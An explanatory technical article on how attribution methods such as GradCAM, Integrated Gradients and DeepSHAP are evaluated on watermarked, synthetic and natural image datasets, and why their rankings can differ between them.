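# Why attribution methods can rank differently on edited or synthetic datasets than on real data

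## What attribution methods compute and why they are hard to score

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class. An attribution method, or saliency method, scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one of those outputs. People use these methods to check whether a classifier is making correct predictions for the wrong reasons. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Cancer is more common among the centre's patients, so a network can do well by detecting the timestamp. If the network relies on the timestamp, a good attribution method should give high scores to the pixels in that corner.

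How attribution methods rank depends on the test images. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three well-known methods. GradCAM beat Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but lost to both on a watermarked version of the same photographs. This reversal is hard to explain partly because the three methods compute different quantities.

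### Logits and attribution maps

An image can be written as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$. For each class $c$, the network computes a number $f_c(x)$, called the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, so a class with a higher logit gets a higher probability. An attribution map for class $c$ is a second list of numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one for each entry of $x$, and can also be drawn as an image.

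It matters whether the map explains the logit or the probability, since the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the logit for "dog" fell. The formulas below use the logit, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does, and drop the subscript $c$ where only one class is involved.

### GradCAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the feature maps inside a convolutional network. Each feature map $A^k$ is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used network, the grids are 14 by 14 cells.

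GradCAM first takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of a feature map (how much the logit would change if that cell's value rose slightly) and averages over the map's $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is large if more of pattern $k$ would raise the logit. GradCAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

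$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

GradCAM's ReLU discards positions that count against the class. Interpolation then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid is 16 pixels wide, so the maps are smooth blobs and cannot single out one pixel, even a decisive one.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. A pattern might raise the logit in one corner and lower it in another, and $\alpha_k^c$ blends the two effects. Networks that average each feature map and feed the results to a single linear layer avoid this problem, because the gradient is the same at every cell. In these networks, the cells of the attribution map before the ReLU also add up to the logit, apart from any constant term, but this is not guaranteed in most networks.

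### Integrated Gradients

One could also take the gradient at the pixels themselves, but the gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

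Their remedy is to compare the picture $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often black, and to collect gradients all the way from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, one fades the image in from a black baseline in small steps, averages the gradient at pixel $i$ over those steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that value, and they advise checking that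 it does.

For example, suppose a linear model takes two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes the logit $f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 1$. The picture $(0.5, 1)$ then has logit 5. The gradients are 4 and 2 everywhere, so averaging them does not change them.

| Baseline image | Logit at baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 4 × (0.5 − 0) = 2 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 4 |
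| White (1, 1) | 7 | 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −2 | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | −2 |

Completeness holds in both rows, since 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 7 = −2. The model and the picture are the same in both, but pixel 2 goes from half the credit to none. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, whatever its weight.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP builds on an older method, DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the picture and a reference image (another word for a baseline) through the network and notes, for every neuron, the difference $\Delta$ between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output with multipliers, where a multiplier is an input's contribution divided by that input's difference. Through a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. Through a nonlinear step from $z$ to $y$,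 the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta z$. Multipliers combine across layers much as derivatives do:

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}$$

The attribution of pixel $i$ is its multiplier with respect to the logit times $x_i - x'_i$, and the attributions again add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Take a neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 10)$ with reference $z = 0$ and actual value $z = 12$. The output rises by 2 when the input rises by 12, so the multiplier is 2/12 and the attribution of $z$ is 2. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input would give 12.

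DeepSHAP repeats this with a set $D$ of reference images and averages the results:

$$\phi(f, x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} \phi(f, x, x^b)$$

With both the black image and the white image as baselines, pixel 1 in the two-pixel model gets an attribution of 0 and pixel 2 gets 1. The two pixels tied when the black image was the only baseline.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced DeepSHAP with a single reference, the average image. The method was meant to estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in output when that pixel is switched from its reference value to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the pixels one at a time. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) corrected this use of an average image.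 It proved that obtaining Shapley values for a set of references requires averaging the attributions rather than the images. The two approaches give the same result for a linear model but generally not for a neural network. Not all benchmarks average the attributions over several references. In their runs on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Li and colleagues set the baseline to 0 for both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, and with one reference DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT.

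Even with many references, DeepSHAP only approximates its target, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes its estimates as biased. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows how much attribution methods can disagree. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, and so does the Rescale rule in the network that Shrikumar and colleagues use for this example. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output changes only when the second input is switched from its baseline value, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders.

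DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT among the methods with this property, and exact SHAP values among the attributions that depend only on the function. DeepSHAP inherits the property from DeepLIFT.

There is no agreed attribution for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, even though the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every method defines importance through its choice of reference, path or propagation rule, and that its results hold relative to that choice. Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation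 between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why photographs have no answer key

When attribution maps disagree, there is no answer key to show which one is right. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and compared maps made with one black reference against maps averaged over 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels received little attribution with the black reference and much more with averaging. The low attribution follows directly from the formula, but the formula doesn't show whether the dark regions mattered to the network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee based their claim that those regions did matter on how the maps looked.

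*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its output. An attribution map is faithful if its scores match what the model used, whether or not they look sensible, so inspecting the map by eye is not enough to evaluate it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them.

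An outline of the object is a tempting substitute for a known correct attribution. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image datasets with such outlines. For more than 7,000 photographs of cats and dogs, it uses the outlined animal in place of a person's explanation of the label. The paper rightly reports agreement with the outlines separately from faithfulness, because a map that matches a cat's outline doesn't show whether the network used the cat or the sofa.

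A classifier could plausibly be relying on the sofa. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, removed the objects and trained networks on what remained. These networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) later estimated that classifiers can get 45.23% of ImageNet images right from the background alone if the best zoom is chosen for each image.

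These figures measure what a network could use, but don't show what an ordinary network does use. When Xiao and colleagues tested networks pretrained on full ImageNet, the networks got only about 12 to 21% of the background-only pictures right. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that just 3.25% of images need their background, again with the best zoom, while Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on their own nine-class photographs needed it for about 35%. So reliance on the background varies a great deal with the network and the test, and no one can determine it from the photograph alone.

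The correct map can also differ between two networks given the same picture. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on the original photographs and another on copies with random backgrounds. The second could barely classify images from the background alone (15% accuracy). A map that is faithful to one network may therefore be wrong for the other, so a single outline cannot be used to score maps for both.

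Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf in which some of the attribution falls on the leaf. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may be wrong. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method. Removing the highlighted pixels and measuring the output doesn't settle the question, because the altered pictures are unlike any in the training data and the output may drop for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still says that researchers can assess faithfulness for language models only through proxies.

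### Three kinds of dataset, and what a ranking is

Researchers who want an answer key therefore make one by deciding in advance which pixels determine the label. In a natural dataset, a photograph of a dolphin is labelled "dolphin", and a network might use the fin, the grey water or both. In a semi-natural dataset, the same photograph has the number 40 stamped on it in white on a small black rectangle, and its label is changed to class 40. Because the researchers have reassigned the labels, the class can be predicted from the number, and the dolphin provides little or no information about it. In a synthetic dataset, the rectangle and number appear on a blank canvas instead of the photograph. Li and colleagues built their watermarked and synthetic images this way, while other synthetic datasets consist of whole rendered scenes.

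For both the stamped photograph and the blank canvas, the rectangle is the known correct answer. But a network trained on ordinary photographs hasn't learned to associate a white 40 with anything, so the researchers have to train a new one on the altered images. They then score attribution maps for this new network, not the original.

With a key one can compute Attr%, a score that Zhou and colleagues define as the share of total absolute attribution inside the known region $R$:

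$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

Natural images have no known $R$, so for these Li and colleagues used ROAD (Remove and Debias), which replaces pixels in order of attribution with estimates from their neighbours and tracks the network's accuracy. ROAD and Attr% can disagree about the same maps. In Li and colleagues' example, one method scores three features 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 1.1 and 100. ROAD uses only the order, so it treats these as identical. If the third feature carries the label, Attr% is 50% for the first method and 98% for the second.

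A ranking orders attribution methods from best to worst under one score, for one model, on one dataset. A claim like "GradCAM beats Integrated Gradients" is incomplete without all three. Li and colleagues used the same score on both CIFAR-100 and the watermarked photographs, but they trained a separate network on each, so the reversal could come from the change in model or the change in images.

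## Building a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known

When photographs are stamped with numbers but keep their original labels, a network can still recognise a dolphin by its appearance and ignore the number, even if the number predicts the class perfectly. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. The dataset's designers had concluded that a correct attribution map should highlight only the background, because their network did well on backgrounds alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so high accuracy did not show which part the network was using.

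Their own procedure first weakens the link between the photographs and their labels, so that a model cannot reach high accuracy from the original content alone, and then edits each photograph according to its new label.

### Reassigning the labels

Take a task with two classes, such as two similar species of tern. For each photograph, the procedure keeps the original label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. Now suppose that a model ignores the edits and names the true species with accuracy $a$. It matches the new label if it is right about the species and the label stayed the same, or if it is wrong and the label flipped. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is therefore

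$$r\,a + (1-r)(1-a)$$

This is a weighted average of $r$ and $1-r$, so it cannot exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.8$, a perfect tern expert scores 80%. With $r = 0.2$, the expert scores 20% but a model that always names the other species scores 80%, so the ceiling is the larger of the two numbers. With $r = 0.5$, the expression is ½ whatever $a$ is, so knowing the species does not help. Zhou and colleagues used this value for their main test and varied $r$ only in a separate experiment.

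For more than two classes, a table replaces $r$ and gives the probability of each new label for each original one. The largest entry in the table is the ceiling on the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the edits. If the new label is drawn uniformly at random from 100 classes, that model's expected accuracy is 1%.

The edits then give the model something else to learn from. For example, one can stamp a watermark on every photograph with a positive new label and leave the negative ones unchanged ("no change" counts as a possible edit). The watermark now predicts the new label perfectly, so a model that detects it can reach 100% accuracy.

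### What 95% accuracy rules out

The ceiling applies to expected accuracy. On a finite test set, a model that ignores the edits can beat it by luck, so Zhou and colleagues bound the probability of this with the tail of a binomial distribution. If the ceiling is $p^*$ and the test set has $N$ images, the probability of at least $k$ correct answers is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

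Their test sets held 100 photographs of each species, so $N = 200$. With $r = 0.5$, a model that ignores the edits can only guess, and it gets 100 right on average. It would get at least 110 right about 9% of the time and at least 120 right about 0.3% of the time. The probability that it would get at least 190 right, for an accuracy of 95% or more, is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$.

With $r = 0.9$, the accuracy ceiling without the edit is 90%, and the probability of getting at least 190 answers correct without it rises to about 0.8%. Among 200 models that all ignored the edit, one or two would probably pass.

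So a model that scores 95% at $r = 0.5$ is using the edit, though it may need only a corner of the watermark. It may also sometimes use other features. Zhou and colleagues accept this possibility for a model that is not perfectly accurate, but they argue that it accounts for at most the 5% of answers the model gets wrong.

### Why the region has to be joint

A model can use the absence of a watermark as well as its presence, so the watermark itself is not always the correct answer for an image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could classify these images using only the top edge, predicting "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful map would then highlight the top edge, even though it has no watermark. A score that counted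 only the bottom edge as correct would penalize this map.

A network that works this way is easy to build. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with a negative connection from a watermark detector and a positive connection from something else in the image responds strongly only when there is no watermark. Hesse and colleagues point out that attribution methods struggle to show this kind of evidence because they score only what is in the picture. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout, but the photograph contains no snout to highlight.

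A missing watermark is easier to handle, because the researchers know where it would have been. For each possible edit $l$, Zhou and colleagues define the effective region $\phi_l(x)$ as the set of pixels in image $x$ that the edit would change. The joint effective region is the union over all the edits:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

In the two-edge example, the relevant region covers both edges in every image. If only positive images get a watermark, the region also covers the same spot in the unedited negative images. The pixels outside the region are the same whichever edit the researchers choose, so with $r = 0.5$ they carry no information about the new label.

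The joint region also prevents a subtler leak. In the dogs-and-birds dataset, cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole whose outline reveals the class, so background pixels can carry information about the foreground. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the region large enough to contain every trace of every edit. This makes the test less demanding, because a larger region also contains more attribution by chance.

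### The bird experiment

Zhou and colleagues first trained a network on a standard set of bird photographs to find the four pairs of species that it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and used 1,000 of them for training. They trained 100 models, each a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, with randomly initialised weights. For each model, they randomly chose one pair of similar species and one type of edit. They labelled each image positive or negative at random, with equal probability, and edited only the positive images.

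The five types of edit imitate accidents that might happen while someone collects a dataset.

| Edit | What changes | Possible real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a circle | Camera movement |
| Brightness | A circle that gets darker towards its centre | Time of day |
| Hue | The colours in a stripe | Faulty colour conversion |
| Noise | Random pixels in a stripe | Data loss |
| Watermark | "IMG" and four digits, somewhere in a fixed rectangle | A photographer's mark |

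The watermark's position varies, so its joint effective region is the whole rectangle.

Seventy of the 100 models exceeded 95% test accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues scored attribution maps only for these. They used Attr%, with the joint effective region as the known region, and expected it to be close to 1 for every edit, whatever the region's size. A map that spreads attribution evenly gets an Attr% equal to the region's share of the image, so interpreting a low score still depends on the region's size.

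They tested five methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; GradCAM; LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a linear model to the network's responses; and a form of SHAP. None consistently had an Attr% near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average Attr% of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image on average. On those averages, a pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, but almost a third of the total fell on pixels that could not predict the label.

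GradCAM is the only method that both studies tested, so this result provides little evidence about the other two methods in Li and colleagues' comparison. Zhou and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients, and their version of SHAP was GradientSHAP, which resembles Integrated Gradients with many baseline images and differs from DeepSHAP.

Most methods also did better on some types of edit than on others, and they often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks predict "negative" by default unless they detect a watermark. They add that a method like LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but cannot easily construct a missing one. Attr% should also rise during training as a network comes to rely on the edit, but it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

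An Attr% of 1 may be too strict a target for some of the edits. If the middle of a photograph is dark, the researchers may have dimmed it, or the bird may be black and the day overcast. The surrounding pixels cannot predict the label by themselves, but they show how bright the scene was, which helps the network interpret the middle. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that an optimal model has to use suppressors when they are available. A faithful map could therefore place some attribution outside the edited region for a brightness edit. There is much less reason for it to do so for the watermark, since a network can detect "IMG" without using the rest of the picture.

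A high Attr% can mislead as well. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs and found that five attribution methods strongly highlighted a watermark whether or not it predicted the class, even for networks trained without watermarks. So a map may score well because the watermark has sharp edges rather than because the method detected what the network learned.

### Unit tests and dry runs

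Zhou and colleagues call their procedure a set of "unit tests", the software engineering term for small checks of a component on cases with known answers. They recommend that developers train models guaranteed to use certain known features, and test their attribution methods on these models before analysing the real one. On their project page, they report that popular methods mostly can't find the known features.

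The main worry was false reassurance. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Zhou argues that anyone who uses an attribution method to show that a model works should first make sure that the method itself works. Failures are more informative than successes in such a test. If a method misses a watermark that the network must be using, there is good reason to distrust it when it finds no watermark in a real X-ray dataset. A method that passes has only been shown to find one kind of artefact in one kind of network. The test is useful even if the method that scores best on watermarks doesn't score best on ordinary photographs, but people who choose a method by its score need the ranking to hold for both.

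### Fully synthetic images

Researchers can avoid relabelling if they generate the images themselves. Generated images have no original content to compete with the chosen features, unless the generator adds it. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed sixteen image datasets and procedures with built-in answer keys, including that of Zhou and colleagues. Some use plain shapes on a uniform background, some use rendered flowers or birds, and others use mosaics of natural photographs. Twelve of the sixteen answer keys mark each pixel only as relevant or irrelevant. Attr% also has other names, such as "Focus" and "relevance mass accuracy".

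*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) uses some of the simplest images. Each is a black 64-by-64-pixel square that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random places. There are twelve combinations of these objects. A rule such as "positive if both boxes are present" assigns the labels. After training a network, Kim and colleagues tested it on new images of every combination. Many combinations differ in only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them is good evidence that the network follows the rule.

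This design allows rules that involve several objects, whereas Zhou and colleagues inserted only one feature at a time. When the label depended on a single object, most methods put more than half of their attribution on it, on average. When it depended on several, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT only just reached one half, and GradCAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Kim and colleagues then kept the objects and rules but replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, which had nothing to do with the label. This lowered the scores, and in the worst-scoring combinations every method was far below one half, even for the single-object rules.

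In these images, the relevant pixels are harder to define when the label depends on an object's absence. If an image is negative because the small box is missing, the box could have been anywhere, so no particular spot should be highlighted. Kim and colleagues' key lists no relevant object for such cases. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline could not highlight the empty space anyway, because that space is also black.

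Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same set, so the background does not predict the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, which Domeniconi and colleagues take as evidence that the classification depends on the shapes. That seems right, but the accuracy does not establish which pixels of a shape belong in the key. An empty circle differs from a filled one in its interior, where the background shows through. If the key contains only the drawn outline, attribution to the interior counts as an error, even though the network may have used those pixels to rule out a filled circle. A joint region would include the interior.

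Even when researchers control everything in an image, there may be more than one reasonable answer key for the relevant pixels. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten solid objects on a grey surface and asked a network questions about them. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the key is the sphere. A different question about the same picture has a different key, so a method cannot do well by always highlighting the most eye-catching object. But if the question is how many objects are the same size as a brown sphere, the key could include only the sphere, the other objects of that size too, or everything the network might check to find them. Arras and colleagues saw no single correct key for such questions, so they made several, from strict to generous.

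One can also measure the key on the trained network instead of deriving it from the design. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To find out how much the beak matters to a network, they render the same bird without it and record how far the output falls:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

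Here $S_j$ is the part and $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without it. Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set, so $x \setminus S_j$ resembles images the network was trained on.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. They distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that the model actually uses. Zhou and colleagues know the first set by design, but they need high accuracy to infer the second. The 2026 framework measures the second set directly, so it can also score attribution maps for inaccurate models, including a time-series classifier with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63.

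Measured keys have a different weakness: they can miss features that are redundant. If the wings and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that delete pixels one after another. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their importance scores assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

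*XAI-Units (2025)* argues that an answer key derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only when paired with a handcrafted model whose workings are known, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. A handcrafted model removes the doubt about what the model uses, but a method that explains it correctly may still fail on a large trained network.

Researchers keep designing new datasets, such as the imitation medical images of *FunnyNodules* (2025), but they still disagree about which attribution method is best. The sixteen studies in the February 2026 survey tested 32 explanation methods in total, and different methods ranked first in different studies. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on context, including the model and the dataset. The survey cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the images, because the studies also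 used different networks and scores and compared different methods.

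## Checking that the retrained model uses the inserted features

Researchers can control which pixels in a dataset predict the label, but not which of those pixels a network learns to use. Early benchmarks checked this by testing the trained network on images with one part missing.

### Pasted objects and matched backgrounds

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photograph collection and pasted them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 pictures of each pairing. Every picture has an object label and a scene label, so Yang and Kim could train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good attribution method should assign more importance to a dog in the object network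 than in the scene network. To confirm that the object network relied more on the objects, they measured accuracy with parts of the pictures removed.

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Zhou and colleagues object that such pictures are unlike the training data, so a network may fail on them because they are unfamiliar, not because it ignores what is left. This could explain failures, but not the 93.1% and 95.5% results. The two failures were also inevitable, because every object appears equally often in every scene. The scene therefore gives no information about the object label, and a network that sees only the scene can only guess. This balance is what proves that the object network uses the objects.

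Another of Yang and Kim's experiments shows that a network may rely only partly on a feature that predicts a class perfectly. They trained a scene network on pictures in which every bamboo forest contained a dog, so that the dog was a perfect clue to that scene. When they removed the dogs, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. In a second network, trained with dogs in all ten scenes, removing them lowered accuracy by only two points. Yang and Kim therefore claim to know only the dog's relative importance, which means that an attribution method should give it more credit in the first network than in the second. GradCAM tracked this difference better than Integrated Gradients did, though Yang and Kim warn that success on BAM does not guarantee correct attributions on real images.

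*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used the dogs-and-birds dataset that Zhou and colleagues criticised, in which all the birds appear against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds with no animals in them, which shows that it had learned to use the backgrounds. The paper then made a stronger claim by comparing attribution maps with an ideal mask that put all the credit on the background and none on the animal.

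The network's accuracy doesn't establish that it used only the planted backgrounds, as the ideal mask assumes. The same kind of network had reached 94% on photographs of dogs and birds without those backgrounds, so the animals were probably easy to learn too. Zhou and colleagues trained a different network from the one Adebayo and colleagues had scored, but theirs could classify these pictures from the animals alone, so the training need not make a network ignore the animals. If a network uses both, a faithful map highlights some of the animal and loses points for it. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.70 to the ideal mask, where 1 is a perfect match, and nobody can say how much of the shortfall was the method's error.

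### A network that skipped half of the answer

Random labels solve this problem, but the network may still use only part of what the researchers inserted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells squares from circles. The network would be equally accurate whether it detected the whole square, the straight sides or just the corners. The paper connects this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many equally accurate models use different information.

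Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated this by training a network on two pictures, one for each class. One picture had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Both objects in each picture were relevant by design. The network classified the two pictures perfectly. When they split each picture in two, it got 100% on the edge objects alone and 50% on the central objects alone. They conclude that the network did not use the central objects at all.

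With two test pictures, 50% means that the network gave both central objects the same label. That could happen even if the centre mattered. Suppose a network computes the score

$$s = 2e + c + 1.5$$

and answers "round" if $s$ is positive. Here $e$ describes the edge object and $c$ the central one, with 1 for round, −1 for rectangular and 0 for missing. The complete pictures score 4.5 and −1.5, and the edge objects alone score 3.5 and −0.5, so the network gets all four right. The central objects alone score 2.5 and 0.5, so it calls both of them round. Its accuracies match those in the experiment, yet the central object accounts for a third of the difference in score between the two complete pictures.

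So the experiment's result may be exaggerated, and a two-picture dataset can't show how often networks ignore features in realistic benchmarks. But it still supports the main conclusion that perfect accuracy does not show that a network uses every feature the designers made relevant.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to skip training and choose the network's weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It starts from a small circuit that detects whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

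$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

This gives 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ therefore gives 1 only when $x$ is exactly $N$. One such detector for each of the red, green and blue values identifies a colour:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers sum these results, so the logit for orange is the number of orange pixels, and each orange pixel contributes equally. Pixels of the other target colours lower the probability of "orange" after the softmax, so the answer key also contains negative contributions.

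The faithfulness test uses this network as a possible counterexample. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$ is supposed to explain, $D$ a dataset, $M$ a measure of faithfulness and $\gamma$ a pass mark. The method is faithful across the class if

$$M(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

A single network with a score below $\gamma$ refutes this, but passing on one network does not prove it, since the method might fail on another.

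For $M$, Zhang and colleagues combine two scores. With $a_j$ for the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ for its entry in the answer key (1 or 0 when signs don't matter), these are

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision, or Attr%, is the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is high only if all the relevant pixels get strong attribution. The $F_1$ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the pass mark is 0.5.

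DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its attributions. It failed when they scored only the positive attributions against the positive pixels, and also when they scored only the negative attributions against the negative pixels. It found the right patches but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Attr% takes absolute values, so a DeepSHAP map can score well on a watermark benchmark and still be wrong about whether a given pixel of the watermark raised or lowered the logit.

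Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, which was only slightly lighter than black. GradCAM passed for positive pixels, but Zhang and colleagues had smoothed the ground truth to allow for its coarse maps. So whether a method passes can depend on a setting that many benchmarks leave at its default.

We know which features a hand-built network uses, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not fully resemble a trained one. To evaluate attribution methods on trained networks, researchers still have to work out what high accuracy can establish about the features a network uses.

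### Why accuracy supports precision but not recall

Zhou and colleagues say their networks are guaranteed to use the inserted feature, but Zhang and colleagues cite that work among the benchmarks that offer no such guarantee. Both are right, because they mean different things by "using" a feature. A network that beats the accuracy ceiling must use something inside the joint effective region, but not necessarily all of it.

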